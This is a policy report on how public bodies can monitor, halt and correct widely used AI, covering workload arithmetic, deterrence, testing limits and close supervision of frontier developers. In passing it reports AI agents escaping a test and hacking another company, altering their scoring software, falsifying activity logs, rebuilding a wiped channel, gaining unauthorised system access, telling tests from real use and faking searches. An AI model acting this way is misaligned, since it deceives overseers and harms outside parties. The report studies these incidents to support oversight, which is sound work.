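# Institutional capacity to monitor and correct powerful AI systems in wide use

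## What oversight of AI in wide use involves

Oversight of AI means watching AI systems and the firms that make them, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some governments now require it by law. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the California law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Laws like these have to deal with two very different things that are both called "wide use".

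ChatGPT is the obvious example of a widely used AI system whose models one company controls. In August 2025, according to the programmer Willison (2025), its maker OpenAI expected it to reach 700 million weekly users within days. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry putting the figure at 1.2 billion, up from one billion two months earlier. By contrast, anyone can download Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Willison was running it on his laptop in November 2026.

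An official worried about ChatGPT has only one company to contact, but must answer to a great many people for any delay. With a downloadable model, the official may have to find thousands of owners, most of whom are doing nothing that matters much to anyone else. The question is how far the number of owners and the size of the audience should determine how large, fast and legally powerful the overseer needs to be.

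In this report, a powerful AI model is a general-purpose model whose misuse or malfunction could cause large-scale harm. "General-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks, as in the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A holder is any organisation or person that can run such a model on its own authority: the developer, a company licensed to host it, or the owner of a copy. An oversight body is a public agency, or a private body acting under public authority, that has a duty to monitor AI systems or their makers.

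### Who can see a system, and who can change it

Most people use powerful AI as a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore keep logs, close an account, change the model's behaviour for everybody overnight, or withdraw it. The oversight body has no direct access to these logs or controls, and sees only what the provider shows it or what the law lets it demand.

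An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy with no connection to the developer, and can alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests. The developer can publish a better version but cannot change copies that people already have. However, many people use open-weight models through a company's servers, and that company can see and control that use about as much as any other provider can.

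People also use AI inside other products. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports the company's figure of more than 2.5 billion people using them each month. Presumably few of them set out to use an AI model. Google owns both the model and the product in this case, but often the two belong to different firms, because developers also sell access through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts the traffic through Google's API at nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute, 40% more than three months before. When the firms are different, the model's provider may not know what the requests are for or who the end users are, while the firm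 that makes the product knows its customers but has little idea what goes on inside the model.

Oversight of AI agents involves checking runs of decisions as well as single outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can independently take actions in pursuit of complex goals with only limited human oversight. It gives the example of an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The trouble lay in a long run of decisions, each made in response to people who had worked out how to manipulate the system, rather than in any one bad output.

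The EU's AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer who uses that system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each party knows. An agent can also affect people who never agreed to deal with it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

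### Holders and reach are separate quantities

Reach is how many people, organisations and critical processes a deployed system affects, and how quickly. A system with few users can still have considerable reach if, for example, it checks drug doses in fifty hospitals.

Reach and the number of holders are separate aspects of a system's spread. They sometimes rise together, but all four combinations of high and low exist. ChatGPT has very few holders and enormous reach. Qwen 3.8 27B on private laptops has many holders, each with hardly any reach. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test had a single holder and did not reach the public until they got out.

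Meta is the remaining case, in which a model has both many holders and great reach. Its assistant, Meta AI, is built into WhatsApp and Instagram and took 20 months to reach a billion monthly users by the company's own count, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. It reached that number in May 2025, when it ran on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta had published. Because Meta could change its own assistant at any time but not the copies of Llama that others held, a regulator who secured a fix from Meta would have protected a billion people but left every independent copy unchanged.

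### Monitoring, halting and correcting

Suppose a popular AI coding assistant has a habit of writing the same security hole into the programs it produces.

Monitoring means noticing patterns of failure in a system's use. A single customer sees one bug and may or may not fix it. The pattern is visible only to someone who can compare many cases: the provider with its logs, a security researcher, or an oversight body that has received enough incident reports (notices that a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm). Developers also test for such problems before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. When these tests miss more problems, oversight depends more on monitoring after release.

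Halting means stopping the effect. The provider of a hosted assistant might block the faulty behaviour or resort to withdrawal, which means ending access to the model or to one version of it, by choice or under an order. No single party can shut off an open-weight assistant, but hosting companies and websites that distribute the weights can still stop offering it.

Correction involves repairing the system so that it stops writing the hole into new code, and repairing the damage already done, which is a very different job. Here, the second job means finding and patching every program that already contains the hole. Most of that work falls on people who have no dealings with the provider and may not know that an AI wrote the code. A provider can therefore fix its system completely and leave the damage unrepaired. Even in the vending machine case, switching off the agent would not have recovered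 the PlayStation.

### What oversight capacity consists of

An oversight body's capacity to do these things depends on its information, expertise, staff and money, legal powers, and speed of action. Plenty of one does not make up for having none of another. For example, an agency that can order a withdrawal but has nobody able to read an incident report will either never give the order or give it at the wrong time.

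Information covers what the body knows about the systems, who uses them and for what, and what has gone wrong. It is not clearly getting easier to obtain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that the leading developers are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what they report. SB 53 is partly an attempt to make companies disclose more. As Singer and colleagues describe its logic, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

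That arrangement exists because the companies hold much of the expertise needed to judge what is disclosed. People with that expertise move between government and industry. *Trust but Verify* had thirteen writers, of whom one has since gone to the California Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. This is a tiny sample, but it gives some sense of how much government and industry hire from the same pool.

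Oversight takes staff and money as well as expertise, because three excellent engineers cannot read ten thousand reports. Singer and colleagues count how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Gardhouse and colleagues think that governing AI agents effectively takes deep technical knowledge and costly investment in institutions, and that governments are struggling to provide either.

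Legal powers determine what the body may demand, inspect, punish or forbid, and to whom those powers apply. They are the part of oversight that legislators can most easily trade away. California lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, removed a rule-making power from the state's Attorney General, and raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The bill kept whistleblower protections and a duty to report certain incidents to law enforcement within 24 hours.

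That deadline concerns the last component, speed, which is the time from the start of a harm to the overseer's response. A report within a day is quick by the standards of most regulation, but ChatGPT gained more than three million users a day in the two months Fry described. Unclear authority can also slow the response. The EU splits enforcement between national market surveillance authorities and its central AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur the division of responsibility between them, which could delay intervention.

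### Current figures

Most of the user numbers come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI reports weekly users while its rivals report monthly ones. The figure of one billion users for Google's Gemini app, which appears in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), comes from the chief executive of Google's parent company. The News in Data lists several company figures alongside estimates by Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app.

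| Service | Company's own figure | Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (autumn 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini app | 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | 662 million |
| Google AI Overviews | over 2.5 billion monthly | – |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | – |
| Claude | none published | 245 million |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | – |

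Google claimed 900 million users for Gemini in the month of Sensor Tower's estimate, over a third more than the 662 million in the table. An overseer who wanted to base duties on the number of users would first have to decide whose figure to use. User counts also leave out business customers. CTV News reported that OpenAI had more than two million of them by the end of July 2026. Use varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

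There seem to be between five and a dozen frontier AI developers, depending on how they are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of five of the top developers. Brookings, a Washington research institute, estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Bengio and colleagues count 12 developers that published or updated a safety framework for their most capable models in 2025.

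There are more powerful models than companies making them, and the number of models is less certain. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, passed that threshold in February 2025. Brookings states that no current model meets it, but Epoch AI is the better guide here because it works from estimates for individual models. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

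There is no comparable count of strong open-weight models. Stanford HAI calls them "more competitive than ever", but that describes their quality rather than their number. Any count would depend on what qualifies as "strong" and whether an altered copy is a new model. Epoch AI treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This makes sense for measuring computing power but is less helpful to an overseer, because further training may be what makes a copy dangerous.

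### Five views

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to build, and their positions fall into roughly five groups. The first favours supervision of the few leading developers by officials who follow each firm continuously, can demand information and may use their discretion. The second puts nonproliferation first and would try to prevent additional actors from getting dangerous capabilities at all. The third wants oversight to grow with use, so that duties and resources increase as a system affects more people and more critical processes. The fourth favours resilience, and would rather strengthen society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whoever holds the technology. The fifth worries mainly that the overseer may misuse its powers or gradually come to serve the firms it oversees (capture), and so wants those powers kept narrow.

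## How the number of holders and the reach of a system change the task

Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement among the five views. An overseer's workload grows with both the number of holders and the reach of each system, but in different ways, and four small calculations show roughly how. Their staffing levels, failure rates and sums of money are illustrative. The answers depend heavily on the failure rates, and nobody knows the real ones for powerful AI.

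### Staff

The simplest way to estimate the staff needed for oversight is to multiply the number of holders by the number of people it takes to watch each one. Suppose close supervision takes 20 people per holder, about as many as the US central bank has assigned to each of the largest American banks. Five holders then require 100 overseers, and 500 holders require 10,000. If the oversight body stays at 100 people, each holder gets one official for one day a week. That is enough time to read what a company submits, but probably not to check whether it is true.

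The overseer has less work when several holders run the same model. If 15 of the 20 people study the model and the other five study how the holder runs it, 500 holders of five models would need 75 people for the models and 2,500 for the holders. That total is about a quarter of the 10,000 needed to study each holder's model separately, but still 26 times the number needed for the five developers. The saving shrinks when holders alter their copies, because each altered copy may need a separate study.

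An agency in this position can hire more staff, watch each holder less closely, or delegate to private auditors, hosting companies or the regulators who already oversee hospitals and banks. If one auditing firm can cover ten holders, the agency has 50 firms to watch instead of 500 holders. Somebody still has to pay those firms to monitor the holders.

### The chance that somebody fails

Let p be the chance that a holder has a serious failure in a given year, for example by failing to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model. If N holders each have this chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1%, this is about 5% for five holders, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Keeping it at 5% with 500 holders would require a p of about 0.01%, so each holder would have to be a hundred times less likely to fail.

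How alarming this is depends on what a single failure does. The average number of failures rises only in proportion to the number of holders, from one every 20 years with five holders to five a year with 500. For most harms the average matters more, and many industries have more than five bad accidents a year. The chance of at least one failure is the better measure when one failure is nearly as bad as many, as when stolen weights end up on the internet for anyone to download.

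A holder can also do harm despite good intentions and reasonable care. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the step's value to the world, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The step happens if even one person goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a couple of dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

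Suppose each holder of a model's weights estimates the value of publishing them and publishes if the estimate is positive. The holders' errors are independent and normally distributed, and the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single holder would then wrongly publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder publishes is about 50% with four holders and 97% with 20.

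Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this situation should share their reasoning, follow a group rule such as a majority vote, or discount their own estimates according to how many others could act. In their example of discounting, two agents should each act only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four agents only if they estimate it to be at least one full standard deviation above. This gives some reason to make holders' duties stricter as the number of holders grows. National laws can impose the necessary restraint, but without international law the problem reappears between countries, and the most permissive country determines the outcome.

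Giving more bodies the power to halt a system is not obviously safer, because the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block something. If ten agencies could each order the withdrawal of a hosted model, the most pessimistic agency would decide, and useful systems would go offline too often.

The main objection that Bostrom and colleagues consider is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have kept quiet if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The unilateralist's curse therefore shows only that adding holders tends to increase unilateral action, not whether AI currently has too much of it or too little.

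The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful for AI, because so many holders run the same few models. Suppose each holder's 1% annual risk comes entirely from a flaw in one model that all 500 use. Then all 500 fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other years. The chance of at least one failure in a year falls from 99% to 1%, but the average is still five failures a year. If half the risk comes from the shared flaw and half from each holder's own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure is 92%. When holders share a model, it is therefore worth studying that model once, very thoroughly, and having a way to reach every holder quickly.

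### Deterrence with a fixed number of inspections

Some holders will cut corners on purpose. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. To deter a firm that cares only about its average profit, the probability of detection times the penalty must therefore exceed the gain from the violation.

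Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a firm $10 million, that the overseer can carry out 50 inspections a year, and that an inspection always uncovers the violation. With 50 firms, each is inspected every year, and a penalty just above $10 million is enough. With 500 firms, the chance of inspection is 10%, and the penalty must exceed $100 million. With 5,000 firms, it must exceed $1 billion. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, so if the typical firm is worth $30 million, 50 inspections can deter at most 150 firms, and raising the fine has no effect on the rest. The overseer then needs more inspections or non-monetary penalties, such as the loss of a licence.

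Even when firms can pay, large fines are an imperfect substitute for inspections. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. But he notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are so severe. He also cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction generally had more effect than the size of the punishment. These studies are only weak evidence about AI companies, which have more legal resources than most people accused of those crimes.

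Becker also counts the harm a punishment does to everyone else. A fine does society almost no net harm, since one party gains what another loses, whereas prison hurts people besides the offender. Withdrawing a widely used AI system is more like prison. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites OpenAI's count of 2.5 million businesses using its products. An order that cut them all off would punish them along with OpenAI, so the company could reasonably doubt that any official would sign it. Wide reach therefore makes withdrawal a less credible punishment, even though it makes the power to withdraw a system more valuable in an emergency.

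Overseers can learn of violations from whistleblowers as well as inspections, and one good whistleblower may be as useful as dozens of inspections. However, penalties do not deter failures that a firm does not foresee. They also do not deter people the overseer cannot identify, such as the anonymous owner of a downloaded copy, whose chance of being caught is close to zero even when there are few holders.

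### Reach and delay

For a widely used system, the useful calculation is the harm a fault does before anyone corrects it, which equals the harm per use, times the number of uses per day, times the number of days it takes to detect and fix the fault.

People sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). The number is surely higher now. The service has gained users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often over time. If one message in 10 million led to serious harm, 2.5 billion messages a day would lead to 250 cases a day. A fault that took 30 days to detect and fix would cause 7,500 cases, compared with 750 if it took three days.

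Cutting the delay by a factor of ten does exactly as much good here as making the model ten times safer, and may well be easier. The overseer does not need ten times the staff, because there is still only one provider to deal with, but it needs the power to act before a dispute is over. If the provider could keep the faulty version running through a 60-day appeal, the appeal alone would add another 15,000 cases.

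Detecting rare harms takes time because it requires many uses. Doctors use a rule of thumb called the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explain for surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30. The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no harm in n uses, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if the harm has probability r per use. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

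*A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a bronchitis drug trial, used the exact version of the formula to get a sample size of 48 patients for a reaction expected in 6% of them. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million uses, the formula gives a sample of about 30 million uses.

| Uses per day | Time to reach 30 million uses | Average number of harms in 30 days |
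|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 17 minutes | 7,500 |
| 10 million | 3 days | 30 |
| 100,000 | 300 days | 0.3 |

When a system is widely used, rare harms appear quickly, but only to someone who can see all the use, normally the provider. An overseer who received one conversation in a thousand would need 12 days to collect 30 million, and about 3,000 people would be harmed in that time. With open-weight models, the evidence may never be gathered in one place. Thirty thousand owners with a thousand uses each also add up to 30 million uses, but the three or so people harmed would be strangers to one another, and each might put the harm down to bad luck.

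The overseer also has to recognise a harm when it appears. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that "zero events" means little unless one knows how thoroughly anyone looked. If a checker recognises only one case in ten, the 30 million uses become 300 million. Nobody can read that many conversations, so most of the checking has to be done by software, which raises false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms for every real case, and somebody would have to review them.

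### Checks before release

Fast correction is of little use if the first case is a catastrophe. It is also of limited use when a developer publishes a model's weights, because copies in other people's hands may never be fixed. Such irreversible harm has to be prevented before release. But rare harms are even harder to spot in testing than after release, because testing covers far fewer queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

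*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that testing misses a rare failure that then occurs in deployment. With a failure rate r, t tests and u uses, the chance is approximately e^(−tr) × (1 − e^(−ur)). For our one-in-10-million harm, a million tests and a single day of ChatGPT at 2.5 billion messages, it is 90%. With 30 million tests, it falls to 5%. If the system will be used only a million times, the chance is 9% with a million tests. How much testing makes sense before release therefore depends on how widely the developer plans to release the system.

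OpenAI has tried to make such tests as realistic as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of their forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. They attributed most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

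The rarity of some failures is harder to overcome with better engineering. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is 300 times as common as one in 10 million. They acknowledge that a one-in-10-million failure would probably not turn up in a million simulated conversations.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. They demonstrated it on fairly small models and on harms with a rate of around one in 10,000, so the saving for much rarer harms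 is uncertain.

Jones and colleagues instead measure how much riskier the riskiest queries in a test become as the test grows, and extend the trend. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method works for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contains, so a test of a thousand queries would cover a million, or only about 35 seconds of ChatGPT use.

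The assumption so far, that harm happens by accident at a steady rate, is wrong when users are trying to cause it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on one attempt, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, so a low average rate offers little reassurance.

The rule of three can also overstate risk, because it gives an upper limit rather than a best guess. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits compounds the overstatement. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that this can make some of them look more common than they are. An overseer who added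 up the upper limits for 50 unobserved AI harms would get an alarmingly high total that meant very little.

### Unequal holders and risk-based targeting

Real holders differ widely in their risk of failure. Suppose that 5 of the 500 have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and the other 495, who run small models for minor purposes, have a 0.001% chance. The chance of at least one failure is then 5.4%, only slightly more than the 4.9% for the five alone. An overseer who treated all 500 like those five would greatly overstate the risk. An overseer can also understate it, because the newest holders may be the least careful, and a single holder with a 50% chance of failure would add more risk than all the others combined.

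This is the case for risk-based targeting, which means concentrating oversight where the expected harm is greatest instead of spreading it evenly. An agency with 100 people might assign four to each of the 20 most worrying holders and leave 20 people for the other 480. Those 20 people should probably choose whom to visit at random, because no penalty can deter a holder that has no chance of being visited. If they manage 48 inspections a year, each of the 480 faces a 10% chance of a visit, and a penalty of a little over ten times the gain can still deter it.

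Targeting works only as well as the agency's ranking of holders. To rank them, the agency needs to know who they are and roughly what they do, and someone planning an attack with a downloaded model will not be on the list. Firms will also try to stay just below any threshold that brings closer attention. Only field evidence can show how well inspectors rank firms in practice.

Automated checks more directly weaken the link between the number of holders and the number of staff needed to monitor them. Software that reads the logs of five hosting companies can read those of 500 for little more than the cost of the extra computing, if they all keep logs in the same format. But if the same software checks every holder, it will miss the same problems at all of them, and the first firm to find a blind spot can tell the others.

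## The case for close supervision of a few developers

If five companies account for most of the danger, a staff of about 100 can watch them all closely. Supporters of close supervision think the danger from frontier AI is roughly this concentrated. They argue that a small expert body is enough while that remains true, provided it can see nearly everything the companies do and stop them when necessary.

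In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Michael Bennett, a political philosopher and fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, builds on this in an essay on what he calls dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team follows one company all the time.

### How supervision works

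Wills would start with a law that bars companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Officials could then read a company's internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings without first opening an investigation.

Bennett thinks the officials should have access to whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. This includes logs of the model's outputs, with customers' identities removed, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also includes "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests and so show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. He would let the officials see the training data only for particular purposes, such as checking whether someone has planted malicious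 examples in it. He doubts that they would need the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

These rights give supervisors discretion, because they can ask for almost anything and have to choose what to ask for. A fixed rule might require the results of ten named tests, but a supervisor who finds one result surprisingly good can ask for the raw data or try to repeat the test.

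Bank supervisors spend most of their time on routine material. Large American banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors meet regularly with people at the bank, from the board down. In these meetings they can ask questions that would be hard to put on a form, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Occasionally they also examine one subject in depth. They look mainly at how the bank manages its risks, and go into the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account seems inadequate.

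The same team stays with one firm long enough to learn how it works and whom to ask. The team does not necessarily have to work on site. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants, but British bank supervisors generally do not work at the banks. Bennett expects AI supervision to be more like bank supervision, but thinks officials who examine a model's internals should do so on the company's premises. Otherwise they would need their own copy of the weights, which thieves could steal.

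Wills expects supervisors to begin gently, for instance by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. Bennett also quotes Wills proposing a power to undo a deployment.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes an oversight team modelled on the one the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses for the largest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to halt development or recall a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

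OpenAI, which would be one of the supervised companies, proposes weaker oversight. Under its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. If the center had too few staff to finish on time, releases would therefore go ahead without the protection of a completed evaluation.

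Legal powers also have to be credible, because companies have little reason to heed a warning if they are confident no order will follow. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

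### Does AI suit this method?

According to Bennett, full supervision of this kind exists only in banking and nuclear power. To explain why, he suggests that it is desirable when firms have a lot to gain from gaming the rules, the firms are hard to understand, and things can go wrong quickly. It is affordable when accidents are very costly and there are few firms. He warns that he worked backwards from two industries, which may be supervised this way for political reasons.

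Gaming is easiest when a company knows in advance exactly what it must report. Bennett is unsure whether AI companies are especially prone to it, although they have enough money at stake to motivate it. Unlike a bank's product, an AI system can game the test too. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in OpenAI's internal tests between May and July 2026, AI agents altered the software scoring them and falsified their own activity logs. An official who received only the scores could not have relied on them, and one who also read the logs would have needed a separate record to check them against.

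The same incident shows how hard these systems are to understand. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Bennett argues that this complexity is a reason for permanent teams, because nobody could learn enough from occasional visits. It is also a reason to keep expectations modest, since twenty officials will not reliably spot in a few days what the company's own engineers missed for two months.

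Officials also have no agreed way to measure how safe a model is, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for giving supervisors discretion rather than fixed rules. He is probably right, but the lack of an agreed measure also makes it harder for anyone else to tell whether supervisors are using their discretion well.

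AI seems to meet the condition of speed. When OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. This happened inside the company, whereas developers do most of their safety checks around the release of new models. Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise before release, particularly when companies use their best models to do AI research. An inspector who came only when a product was ready to launch would be too late for those risks. Wills values supervision partly because officials would learn of capabilities that a company knows about but has not made public.

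Bennett simply assumes that AI accidents could be about as costly as those in banking and nuclear power, and Wills accepts that many of the worst risks are still speculative. But the case for supervision does not depend heavily on that assumption, because a hundred supervisors are cheap. If each one costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, the total is $50 million a year. They would pay for themselves by preventing one $1 billion accident every 20 years. They may do more harm by delaying useful products for no good reason, and that harm is much harder to estimate.

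Governments could start with something lighter than close supervision, like the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Wills also wants to hold off on rigid rules, but he wants officials who can follow up on what the companies disclose. Finding and training such people takes time, and Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately.

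### What the company chooses to show

A supervisor with unlimited rights to information still depends heavily on the company. Bennett concedes that no team could read everything, so the supervisor has to rely on material that the company has selected and summarised. Employees can also keep things off the record by discussing them privately in person.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident took up one transcript, an official who read 1,000 of them at random would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing any of the four incidents. To find such rare incidents reliably, the official needs to know what to look for and be able to order a search of every transcript.

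A supervisor of several companies is well placed to check all of them for a problem found at one. It could have told every developer to run the same search on the day it heard about OpenAI's agents. Bank supervisors call this a horizontal examination. They used it more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics said that they had studied banks one by one and neglected the risks that arose between them. Supervising several developers also makes selective reporting riskier, because if four report incidents and a similar one reports none, the supervisor can examine that one next.

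Bennett replies that the company and its supervisors have to deal with each other for years. A company that seems to be hiding something can expect a longer and more expensive investigation, and supervisors who want cooperation have a reason not to make pointless demands. He adds that overseers with weaker rights have a worse version of the same problem. This is a good argument for supervision rather than annual reports, but it does not show that even the best access is enough. The long relationship also increases the risk of capture.

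### Choosing the companies

Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier. By comparison, the United States has eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of supervision and 54 nuclear plants. The number of frontier AI developers is therefore manageable for now, but the law still needs a way to identify them.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI regulation should target companies rather than models or uses. They compare banking with pharmaceuticals. What a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think widely used AI is more like banking, because attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it, so it needs continued monitoring. A developer can also create risks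 that do not come from any one model, for example by failing to guard a dangerous algorithmic secret or by hiring a saboteur.

They object to regulating models because they see no good trigger for it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that line but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly by using more computing power to answer each question. It is also unclear whether the training total should include failed runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. A law could refer directly to dangerous capabilities instead, but then companies would have a reason not to look for them.

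Regulating uses of AI would cover far more people than supervising a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required companies to assess the AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also have little chance of detecting or correcting a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

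Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and officials without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a training run. A developer might try to evade the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the attempt would be fairly obvious.

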